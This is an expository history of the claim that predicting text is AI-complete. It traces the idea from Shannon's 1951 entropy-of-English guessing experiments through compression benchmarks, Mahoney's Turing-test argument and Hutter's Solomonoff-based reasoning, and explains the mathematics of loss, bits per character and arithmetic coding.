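# History of the claim that language modeling is AI-complete

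## What the claim says, and the ideas it rests on

Language modeling is the task of predicting how a text continues. This is often easy, as when nearly every reader of English expects "America" after "the United States of". Other continuations take knowledge or reasoning to predict. To complete "The train left at 9:40 and the trip took two hours and thirty-five minutes, so it arrived at ___", a reader has to do the sum and get 12:15. Some researchers have argued that ordinary writing poses so many prediction problems, of every difficulty, that a machine would need general intelligence to predict it perfectly, or even as well as people do. In the field's slang, this would make language modeling "AI-complete". *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) gives an example in which filling in "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering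 "What are roses?"

People who expected larger language models to become intelligent have relied on this claim, as have people who feared that outcome. They have not always meant the same thing by it, and its meaning depends heavily on what "predict" and "perfectly" mean.

### Scoring a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what came before. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, gives the example "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to ___". The model assigns a probability to every word from "a" and "aardvark" to "zucchini", including likely continuations such as "drink" and "study". Modern models work with tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, so the task is called next-token prediction.

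A model of this kind looks only one token ahead, but its predictions still fix the probability of any whole text. One multiplies them together:

$$P(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1})$$

Here $P(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose a model reads "Roses are red" as three tokens and assigns them these (invented) probabilities:

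| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Roses | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| are | 1/4 | 2 |
| red | 1/8 | 3 |
| Whole text | 1/32,768 | 15 |

The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole text. The model's loss is the average surprisal, here 15/3 = 5 bits per token. Perplexity expresses the loss as an effective number of equally likely choices, here 2 to the power 5, or 32.

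Training reduces this loss. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, to autocomplete. The network takes in text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to possible next words. Training then adjusts the network slightly to make the actual next word more probable in similar contexts.

Two conversions come up constantly. Software libraries such as PyTorch usually compute the loss with natural logarithms, which gives an answer in "nats". One bit is about 0.693 nats, so the 3-bit token above costs 2.08 nats, and dividing nats by 0.693 gives bits back. The other conversion is from tokens to characters. Different models cut text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare, and for this reason Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, divide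 the total cost by the number of characters instead:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{\text{total cost of the text in bits}}{\text{number of characters in the text}}$$

"Roses are red" has 13 characters, including spaces, so 15 bits for the whole text is about 1.15 bits per character. If another model split the same text into five tokens and gave it the same overall probability, its loss would be 3 bits per token and its perplexity would be 8 instead of 32, even though it predicted the text equally well. Its bits per character would still be 1.15. A more typical loss of 2.0 nats per token equals 2.89 bits per token, or a perplexity of 7.4. If tokens average four characters, that is 0.72 bits per character.

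No predictor can get the loss on real writing down to zero, because the earlier text doesn't fully determine what a writer will write next. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the source. For example, if a source emits A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, a model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits per symbol, and no other model can match it. A model that gives each letter a probability of one third has a loss of 1.585 bits. Nobody can compute the entropy of English directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities, but Claude Shannon's guessing experiments of 1951 put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. "Perfect" prediction therefore means a loss equal to the entropy, which requires exactly the right probabilities but still allows frequent wrong guesses.

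### Prediction as compression

Much of the early argument for the claim came from people who worked on file compression. Lossless compression means storing a text in fewer bits while still letting a program recover it exactly. One way to do this is to give short codes to likely texts and long codes to unlikely ones, which requires knowing how likely each text is. A language model supplies the probabilities, and a method from the 1970s called arithmetic coding turns them into codes.

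Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through an example with an alphabet of three symbols, A, I and X, and the message AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's predictions for the first symbol:

- A has probability 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45.
- I has probability 0.30 and gets 0.45 to 0.75.
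- X has probability 0.25 and gets 0.75 to 1.

The first symbol is A, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval in proportion to the model's predictions for the symbol after A: 0.2 for A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X. The second symbol is I, so the coder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After two more rounds, for X and the final I, the remaining interval is about 0.322 to 0.341.

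Any number in that interval identifies the message, so the coder looks for one with a short binary form. Each binary digit halves the range of possible numbers, and the digits 0101010 narrow it to between 0.328 and 0.336, which is entirely inside that interval. Those seven bits are the compressed file, whereas ordinary text encoding would take four bytes, or 32 bits. To decode the file, a program with the same model repeats the divisions. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first symbol was A. Within that range, it lies in the share for I, so the second symbol was I. The program continues until it has recovered all four symbols.

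The width of the final interval is the product of the predicted probabilities, which is the probability the model gave to the whole message. Here it is about 0.019, so the ideal code length is 5.7 bits. The actual code for the whole message is always less than two bits longer than the ideal, so the overhead is negligible on a long text. Bits per character therefore measures both how well the model predicts and how large the compressed file is. This relationship is still in everyday use. For example, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the length of an arithmetic code as approximately the model's summed log loss.

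Conversely, any compressor can be used as a predictor. If adding a certain symbol makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect assigned that symbol a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate text with gzip, a common compression program. When given a Wikipedia passage on the House of Lords to continue, gzip produced strings of near-random letters, while the language model Chinchilla produced fluent sentences about life peers.

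On the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, gzip shrank the text to 32.3% of its size, and the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, shrank it to 8.9%. A byte is 8 bits, so those are about 2.6 and 0.71 bits per byte. But the decoder also needs the model, whose parameters take up about 14 billion bytes, and counting them makes the compressed file 14 times the size of the original. Huang and colleagues reply that the model's size becomes negligible once it compresses enough text. That is fair, but it is a different standard for a good compressor from the one used in a contest that counts the program's size.

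Prediction and compression are mathematically the same problem, and this is as true for gzip as for Chinchilla. This equivalence alone doesn't establish anything about intelligence, so the claim that language modeling is AI-complete needs a further argument about what is in the text.

### Where "AI-complete" comes from

The term "AI-complete" is usually credited to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, in the 1980s. It plays on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be converted into it quickly. Such a conversion is called a reduction. Because of these reductions, a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Theorists prove that the reductions exist, as Richard Karp did for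 21 problems in 1972.

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete". It keeps the implication that solving one such problem would solve the others, but usually without a proof. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the creation of human-level intelligence, and adds that such a problem is "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are seeing as well as a human and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. The 1991 entry states that all attempts so far had foundered on the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to need. The 2003 version repeats the sentence with the date changed.

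In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy collects published conjectures that problems as varied as machine translation, commonsense planning, dreaming and foreign policy are AI-complete. He also tries to define the term exactly, using a "human oracle", a function that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

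Yampolskiy's proof takes any problem people can solve, poses it to the machine as a question in the test, and treats the human solution as the expected answer. This is a reduction of a sort, but it depends mostly on how the oracle is defined, and nobody has a mathematical description of what human minds can do. An earlier attempt, in 2003, counted a problem as hard only if the AI community agreed that it was. The *AI-complete* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with AI, seems right that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is.

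In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2009) uses the related term "AI-hard", which he calls informal and applies only to systems that read or write natural language, leaving out vision and robotics. He offers something like a reduction from passing the Turing test to modeling text, but it depends on assumptions about people that are far from proven. The claim that language modeling is AI-complete is therefore best read as a conjecture with a supporting argument.

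### Three versions of the claim

The *ideal version* holds that perfect prediction of text would require general intelligence. This could well be true even if nobody could build a perfect predictor, and perfect prediction may be far beyond human ability. The online essay *LLMs and computation complexity* compares completing "United States of ___" with filling in a blank that holds the result of applying a hash function 500 times. (A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only practical way to learn the output is to run it.) No person could fill in the second blank unaided, but a perfect predictor would have to wherever such strings appear in text. The essay concludes that language models can't do it either, because they perform the same amount of computation for every token. This is a good point about answers a model must give in one step. It is weaker against a model that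 can write out its working first, though a model scored on predicting someone else's finished text can't do this.

The *human-level version* is the claim that a machine that predicts text as well as people do would be as intelligent as people. This target might be achievable. On his web page *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, Mahoney compared compression results with Shannon's range for human guessers and inferred that "the AI problem is close to being solved".

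That inference is weak because loss is an average. Two models might do equally well on 999 tokens out of every 1,000, with the remaining token requiring reasoning, like the train's arrival time. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, its loss on that token is 1 bit. If the other gives it 1/1,024, its loss is 10 bits. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the difference is 9/1,000 of a bit per token. A model could make up that difference by being slightly better at spelling surnames or reproducing boilerplate, and so reach the human average without being able to reason as people do. A failure to match the human score would also be hard to interpret, since it might come entirely from tokens that have little to do with thinking.

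The *practical version* is a forecast that training real models to predict text better will produce general intelligence. Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models* gives the usual reason to believe it, that next-word prediction on a huge and varied body of text forces a model to learn many tasks at once. As evidence, Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis*, points to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after training only on next-word prediction. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

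That evidence strongly supports the idea that better prediction goes with more ability among the models that existed in early 2024. It cannot show what perfect prediction would require, or that the trend continues all the way to general intelligence. It also concerns models straight out of pretraining. Developers now give their models much more training after that, so a finished product's abilities are poor evidence about next-token prediction alone.

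Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a theoretical result that falls somewhere between the ideal and the practical. They show that optimizing next-token prediction over a recurrent neural network, a common older design, yields a model that closely approximates its training text. No test of limited complexity can distinguish the model's output from real text by examining a stretch of upcoming tokens, however long the stretch. Training on one token at a time can therefore capture structure that runs across whole documents. Whether producing text that resembles the training text this closely requires general intelligence depends on what the training text contains.

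Objections also tend to apply to one version of the claim and not the others. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke. Surprisingly many came down to learnability: a computer could produce human-level language, and a network could represent how to do it, but no model could learn it from a feasible amount of data. If such an argument is sound, it refutes the practical version but not the ideal one. Conversely, models might become generally intelligent while their loss is still well above the entropy of English, which would confirm the practical version without showing whether perfect prediction requires intelligence.

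## Shannon's guessing game and the entropy of English, 1951

To say that a machine predicts text as well as people do, one has to know how well people do it. The figure that most later authors used goes back to *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, published in January 1951 by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories who had founded information theory three years earlier. Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, not people's ability to predict it, but he used readers of English because they were the best means he had of measuring it.

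Shannon first estimated the entropy of English from letter counts. In an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each character carries log₂ 27 = 4.76 bits for someone who knows nothing about English. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.03 bits. Knowing the previous letter as well reduces it to 3.32 bits, and knowing the previous two to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he turned to readers. Anyone who speaks a language, he wrote, "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language".

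### The experiments

In Shannon's first test, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each guess, the experimenter said whether it was right and, if it wasn't, gave the correct letter. In a passage of 129 letters and spaces that began "The room was not very light", the subject got 89 right, or 69%. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. For example, the subject missed the first three letters of "reading" and then got the other four.

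Shannon then had the subject keep guessing each letter until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses it took. The text this time was a sentence about motorcycles having no reverse. Of its 102 letters and spaces, the subject got 79 on the first guess, 8 on the second, 3 on the third, and 2 each on the fourth and fifth. The remaining 8 took more than five guesses. The "r" that begins "reverse" took 15, while the "e" after it took one. Shannon called such results typical of a good subject with ordinary literary English, and noted that subjects generally scored somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific work and poetry.

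For the larger experiment behind the famous numbers, Shannon picked 100 passages of 15 letters at random from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and had the subject guess each one letter by letter. That gave 100 trials for each amount of preceding text, from no letters to 14, though for no letters and one letter he calculated the best possible score from frequency tables. The subject could consult letter tables, a list of common words and a dictionary. In a similar test, the subject saw 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100.

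In a side experiment, the subject also guessed backward, predicting the letter that came before the known ones. The subject found this much harder, but correct first guesses fell only from 70 out of 101 to 66. In theory, the entropy is the same in both directions.

### The reduced text and the identical twin

Suppose one copies out the passage from the single-guess test but writes a dash for every letter the subject guessed correctly. "Reading lamp on the desk" becomes:

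`REA----------O------D---`

Shannon called this the reduced text. He pointed out that the whole original could be recovered from it with the help of an identical twin of the guesser, "mathematically, not just biologically identical", even though most of the information seems to be missing. The twin starts from the same point and, given the same preceding text, makes the same guesses as the original guesser. A dash in the reduced text means the guess was right, while a letter means it was wrong and gives the correction. After each guess, the twin therefore has the correct text so far and can continue to the end.

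The same method works when the reduced text consists of numbers. For a 5, the twin makes five guesses and keeps the last. Shannon noted that two identical "prediction devices" could replace the twins, one to reduce the text and the other to restore it. This is compression with a predictive model, described decades before anyone used a neural network for it. The scheme also explains why the guesses can be used to estimate entropy. The reduced text and the original contain the same information because each can be recovered from the other, and the reduced text is much easier to analyze because most of it is 1s.

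### From guesses to bits

Let $q_i$ be the fraction of letters that the subject gets on guess number $i$, and let $F$ be the average uncertainty about the next letter, in bits, for a given amount of preceding text. Shannon proved that, for a subject who always guesses letters in order of their true probability,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

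where $q_{28}$ is zero. The right-hand side is the entropy of the guess numbers, treated as if they had nothing to do with each other. The left-hand side is easier to see in an example. Take an invented subject who gets 80% of letters on the first guess, 10% on the second, 5% on the third and 5% on the fourth:

| Guess $i$ | $q_i$ | Upper bound: $q_i \log_2 (1/q_i)$ | $i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})$ | Lower bound: previous column × $\log_2 i$ |
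|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The bounds are 0.50 and 1.02 bits per letter, and each corresponds to a different kind of text. The upper bound corresponds to a text in which every letter is equally hard to predict: the most likely letter always has an 80% chance, the second 10%, and the third and fourth 5% each. The lower bound corresponds to a text in which 70% of letters are certain, 10% have two equally likely candidates and 20% have four. The entropies of these three groups are 0, 1 and 2 bits per letter, which average out at 0.50 bits. Both texts would produce the same record of guesses. The method can only give a range because the record shows how the subject ranked the letters but not how confident the subject was.

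These are some of the results that Shannon obtained for Malone's book:

| Letters already known | Right on first guess (%) | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The last row is the source of "0.6 to 1.3 bits per character". Shannon himself put the entropy of ordinary literary English at around one bit per letter when statistical effects over up to 100 letters are included.

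Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds for any guesser, but the proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal one, which no person is. Shannon acknowledged this, but added that some rough calculations made him reasonably confident of the lower bound anyway. That bound, 0.6, applies to the uncertainty that remains after 100 letters. A reader who had seen a whole chapter might do better, and Shannon allowed that English could be more redundant still if one included structure across paragraphs and chapters.

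Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four modern language models on a version of the game using web pages. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of leveling off, though on poetry they seemed to level off. If the decline on ordinary prose continued forever, the entropy of English in the strict sense could be zero, although no measurement so far requires that. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter is therefore not a limit for a model that reads long documents.

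### One reader and one book

At the end of his article, Shannon thanks his wife, "Mrs. Mary E. Shannon", for help with the experimental work. According to *Entropy of English text* (Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts, 1998), she was the only subject. The best-known estimate of how well people predict English is therefore based on one person's guesses about text from a single biography.

The estimate was rough even as a measurement of her predictions. With 100 trials, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The noise is visible in the table, where she did better with 7 letters known than with 14, although an ideal predictor never does worse for knowing more. The upper bound also depends a good deal on very late guesses, and there were only a handful of them. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney recalculated the bounds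 from the 100-letter trials and got 0.65 and 1.24 bits from the raw counts. After he smoothed the counts to allow for late guesses that happened not to come up, he got 0.68 and 1.43. Shannon had also done some smoothing, so his figure of 1.3 depends partly on how the counts are smoothed.

Results varied with the reader and the text. Moradi and colleagues asked eight people to guess the next letter after seeing 31, and their upper bounds for a single signal processing textbook ranged from 1.62 to 2.28 bits. They also describe a 1955 study by Burton and Licklider, which used ten novels and a different subject for each. It found no clear improvement once readers knew more than about 32 letters, which contradicted Shannon's finding that 100 letters help.

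In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King found a way to recover the confidence that guess numbers leave out. They made their subjects bet. A subject divides her capital among the 27 possible characters, and whatever she has put on the correct one pays 27 to 1. To make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should bet on each character in proportion to its probability. Her winnings then reveal how good her probabilities were. As Tune (2013) sets it out in *Information Theory*, if she starts with one dollar and has $S_n$ dollars after $n$ characters, the estimate is

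$$\hat{H} = \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

A subject who always bet half her money on the right character would multiply her total by 13.5 each time. The base-2 logarithm of 13.5 is 3.75, so her estimate would be 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit per character, which is the information content of an outcome with probability 1/2.

Twelve people bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. Their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, and *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that a weighted average of all the betting schemes reached 1.25. Later authors often quoted 1.25 as the human level, but none of the twelve did that well alone. Tune gives 1.34 for the same book, so the result depends on how one pools the bettors. Mahoney objects that people tend to overrate unlikely events, so they would waste money on improbable letters and push the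 estimate up.

The largest study of this kind, *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), ran Shannon's game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. It also tried the betting game, but most participants gave up before finishing. First-guess accuracy rose fairly steadily with context, reaching nearly 80% at 100 characters. The steady rise supports Shannon against Burton and Licklider, and the 80% figure is very close to Mary Shannon's score.

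Ren and colleagues had enough data to test how inaccurate a small experiment could be. They repeatedly drew 100 sessions at random (a session is one person's attempt at one sentence) and estimated the upper bound from each draw. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from 1.12 to 1.47 bits. Small samples also gave estimates that were too low on average, because they tend to miss the rare letters that take many guesses. Getting the spread under 0.1 bits took about 1,000 sessions. By this standard, Shannon's 1.3 could easily have been off by more than 0.1 bits, and it was more likely to be too low than too high.

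Ren and colleagues' headline figure of 1.22 bits seems to vindicate him, but it comes from only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character. The estimate from all the sessions was about 1.41. They justify using the best sessions by saying that entropy concerns the best possible prediction. That is reasonable up to a point, but picking sessions by score also picks easy sentences and lucky guesses, so the result looks better than a skilled reader would do on fresh text. The figure is also extrapolated to unlimited context from data on the first 70 characters. In addition, the participants were unsupervised and could have searched for the sentences online.

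| Source | Who predicted | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | One person | Jefferson biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | 12 people, betting | Jefferson biography | 1.29 to 1.90 alone, 1.25 combined |
| Moradi and colleagues | Eight people | Signal-processing textbook | 1.62 to 2.28 |
| Ren and colleagues | 683 people online | Newspaper sentences | About 1.41, or 1.22 for the best sessions |

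All of these figures except the 0.6 are upper bounds. They suggest that a good reader with a sentence or two of context needs between 1.2 and 1.5 bits per character. An ordinary reader, or a good one with unfamiliar material, may need considerably more, so no single number represents human performance.

### The human figure becomes a target

In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM (1992) used a language model instead of human subjects. No model's loss can be below the entropy, so testing any model on text not used to build it gives an upper bound, and a better model gives a tighter one. They built a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, from 583 million words of news reports, legal depositions, office mail and other text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words from 500 American documents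 published in 1961, and obtained an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character. A standard compression program of the time needed 4.43.

Brown and colleagues thought that people could probably do better, because the trigram idea leaves out meaning, discourse and the larger structure of sentences. As linguistics, they wrote, it "seems almost moronic". They called the paper a "gauntlet thrown down before the computational linguistics community" and proposed the Brown Corpus as a standard test, on which they hoped to see ever lower bounds. They promised that lower scores would bring practical gains, such as better speech recognition, machine translation and spelling correction, but did not promise intelligence.

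The IBM model's 1.75 bits per character and Shannon's 1.3 came from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure the human advantage. The model had to predict 95 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, while Shannon's subject had only 27 to choose from. To make the comparison fairer, Teahan and Cleary reduced the text to 27 characters and used a program that counts which letters have followed each short run of letters. Trained on the rest of Malone's multivolume life of Jefferson, the program reached 1.49 bits per character on the last chapter of the book Shannon had used. Adding a collection of Jefferson's own writings to the training text lowered this to 1.46. The bettors in Cover and King's experiment still did better on their short passage, with a combined 1.25 against the program's 1.73.

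People predicted text better than computers did, even though they keep far worse statistics. Teahan and Cleary estimated that a 30-year-old has heard between 35 and 550 million words, at most about as many as the IBM model was trained on. In *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, Kontoyiannis (1997) attributed people's advantage to their grasp of context and meaning. They can guess how a character in a novel will react, or rule out a mathematical term in the middle of a Bible commentary. He wrote that Cover and King's result had been the benchmark for new compression algorithms for 18 years. He also reported Cover's remark that once a computer compresses text as well as the best human, "we should say that the machine understands the text".

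This reasoning turns a measurement of English into a test for machines: if understanding accounts for the human lead, a machine that closes the lead must have acquired understanding. But a machine might close it some other way. Teahan and Cleary saw no reason why machines should not eventually beat people, since machines can keep more consistent and accurate statistics. Kontoyiannis left open whether sheer memory and speed would let computers overtake human performance. Moradi and colleagues reported a small example of a program beating a person without understanding the text. Given only three letters of context, a simple learning program trained on part of a novel scored 2.46 bits on other passages from the book, while a person scored 2.62.

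Mahoney nevertheless treated predicting text as well as a human as equivalent to solving artificial intelligence, and this became the basis of his later work on compression contests. One model from 1996 had reportedly reached 1.22 bits per character, already within Shannon's range, and Mahoney wrote that the uncertainty lay "not in the models, but in the human benchmark". To narrow it, he had a compression program play the guessing game, since he could calculate the program's true loss and see where it fell between the two bounds. As he gave the program more text, its true loss moved from near the upper bound toward the lower one. He assumed that the same holds for people and put the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less. This was a large extrapolation, because the program looked at only the last five letters.

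Shannon's article doesn't discuss machine intelligence. It mentions predicting machines only as parts of a communication system and in a remark that a "machine or person guessing in the best way" would name letters in order of probability. Shannon wrote that speakers' familiarity with "words, idioms, cliches and grammar" lets them proofread a text or finish someone's sentence. He didn't say that prediction calls on everything a person knows, though his mathematics is consistent with that idea. For his purposes, a human score was an upper bound on the entropy of English, which a better predictor would lower. On that reading, a machine that scores below 1.3 bits shows only that the old bound was loose.

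## Mahoney, Hutter and the compression prizes

Shannon's experiments measured how well people predict English, but they don't explain why a machine that predicted equally well would have to be intelligent. Matt Mahoney, who wrote several compression programs, argued that it would in his rationale for the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a public ranking he started in 2006. It ranks programs by how small they can make a billion bytes of Wikipedia. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, came to compression from a mathematical theory of rational agents, and he pays prize money for progress on the same task.

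### Answering the judge

Mahoney's argument concerns P(s), the probability that people would say or write a given string s, which may be anything from a word to a whole conversation. Nobody can write these probabilities down, but Mahoney argues that people must know them implicitly because human speech and writing follow this distribution by definition. This is a loose sense of "know", since behavior can follow a law without any knowledge of it, as a falling stone follows the law of gravity.

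People have a feel for which strings are likely, and it has practical uses. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound nearly the same, so a speech recognizer can't choose between them by sound alone. It has to multiply how well each phrase fits the sound by how probable the phrase is, which it gets from a language model. Programs that read scanned pages or translate text have the same problem.

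Now suppose a machine can compute P(s) for every possible string. A judge in a Turing test types a question q. For each possible answer a, the machine computes

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

where qa is the question followed by the answer. It then picks an answer at random in proportion to these probabilities. Say that "What color is the sky?" has a probability of one in a million, and that the same question followed by "Blue" has a probability of 0.7 in a million. The machine then answers "Blue" 70% of the time. For the next question, q is the whole conversation so far. The machine's answers have exactly the same distribution as a person's, so the judge has nothing to go on. This includes mistakes: the machine would get long multiplications wrong as often as people do. Passing the test this way would show human-level ability and nothing beyond it.

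Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, so that both would answer any question the same way. He also assumes that the judge uses P to evaluate answers, and so notices any answer that differs from the judge's own. Mahoney argues that dropping either assumption only helps the machine. If people differ, the judge will expect some variation, and the machine no longer has to copy its human opponent exactly. If the judge can't recognize an unlikely answer, the machine can give one without being detected.

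The second of these replies is convincing. The first leaves it unclear whose P the machine should compute, since people differ. The obvious choice is to pool everybody's. People rarely say they grew up in Ohio in one answer and in Leeds in the next, so a conversation containing both answers has a very low probability under the pooled P. A machine that computed this P exactly would therefore almost never say "Leeds" after saying "Ohio", and it would come across as one person chosen at random. Mahoney's reasoning holds up well as an argument for the ideal version of the claim.

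### Average loss and hard questions

The argument is much weaker as a reason to trust a benchmark. The machine in the argument needs the right probabilities for every question a judge might ask, while a benchmark measures average loss on one file. If a model wastes 10 bits once in every million characters, its loss rises by 0.00001 bits per character. Over a billion characters, that amounts to 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 wasted bits, or 1,250 bytes. The best programs compress the benchmark file to a little over 100 million bytes, so fixing all 1,000 mistakes would improve the score by about one part in 85,000.

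Yet wasting 10 bits means giving the right continuation a probability about 1,000 times too low. If people would answer a question a certain way half the time, this machine would give that answer about once in 2,000 tries. Judges choose their own questions, and one who found such a question could expose the machine at once.

A model that wasted few enough bits per character, on average, would pass the Turing test if the average were taken over the right text. If it wasted only 0.00001 bits per character on the answers people give in actual Turing tests, it would waste 0.05 bits in a conversation with 5,000 characters of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, a judge who read one such conversation, equally likely to be with a person or the machine, could identify which it was at most 57% of the time. But the benchmark file comes from an encyclopedia, which contains few conversations with suspicious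 judges. The file's entropy is also unknown, so no one can tell from a score how many bits a program is still wasting.

### Compression by people and knowledge without words

One objection to Mahoney's argument is that people answer questions and translate languages well but can't compress text at all. Mahoney agrees that they can't, but replies that they do the hard part of compression well, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod" or "roses red are". The remaining part, turning probabilities into codes, is easy for a computer but not for people, because the compressor and decompressor must use exactly the same probabilities. No two people agree exactly about every string, and one person's estimates change with learning and forgetting. Shannon imagined identical twins for the same reason. The reply succeeds because people lack only a way to repeat their own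 predictions exactly, which has little to do with intelligence.

Another objection is that people learn much of what they know without words, for instance by looking at the sky. Mahoney answers that a blind person can still say what color the sky is, having heard it from others. He grants that nobody can learn from words alone how to swim or how to recognize a face or a new smell. But he sees no way to test such knowledge in words either, so it wouldn't matter in a Turing test.

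This narrows the conclusion, which makes it easier to defend. A machine that passed the test might still be unable to do most of what people do with their bodies. Some facts that can be put into words may also appear in too little text for a machine to learn them. In 2009 Mahoney called it an open question whether a machine could learn a language model from unlabeled text alone.

### Hutter's argument from the shortest program

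Hutter's case for compression doesn't mention judges or conversations. It builds on a general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Take every program that some fixed computer could run, and keep those whose output begins with the data x seen so far. Each is a hypothesis about where the data came from. Solomonoff gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, and adds up the weights:

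$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The probability that the next symbol is b is then M(xb)/M(x), the same kind of ratio that Mahoney's machine uses to answer a question.

Solomonoff's method can make predictions because it prefers short programs. Without that preference, the data wouldn't favor any continuation over another, because every possible continuation has some program that fits it. Suppose the data are "01" repeated 50 times. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints it 50 times and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data but give different next symbols. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first one's weight, and the method predicts a 0 with high confidence. Hutter gives a similar example in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, using 1,000 digits that look random. Someone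 who recognizes them as digits of π can replace them with a short program and also predict the next digit.

Solomonoff's method comes with a strong guarantee. Let μ(x) be the true probability of the data, and suppose that a program of K bits can compute it. That program is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so M(x) is at least 2 to the power −K times μ(x), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives, again up to a constant,

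$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K$$

The method therefore wastes at most about K bits, no matter how long the data is. For example, if describing how people write took a billion bits, the waste over a trillion characters would average at most about 0.001 bits per character.

In 2000 Hutter combined this method with decision theory and called the result AIXI. An agent and its environment take turns exchanging messages, and the environment also sends a numerical reward. AIXI considers every program for the environment that fits the whole exchange so far, weights each by length as Solomonoff did, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Mahoney describes AIXI as guessing that the shortest consistent program controls the environment, but it actually averages over all the consistent programs, and shorter ones get more weight.

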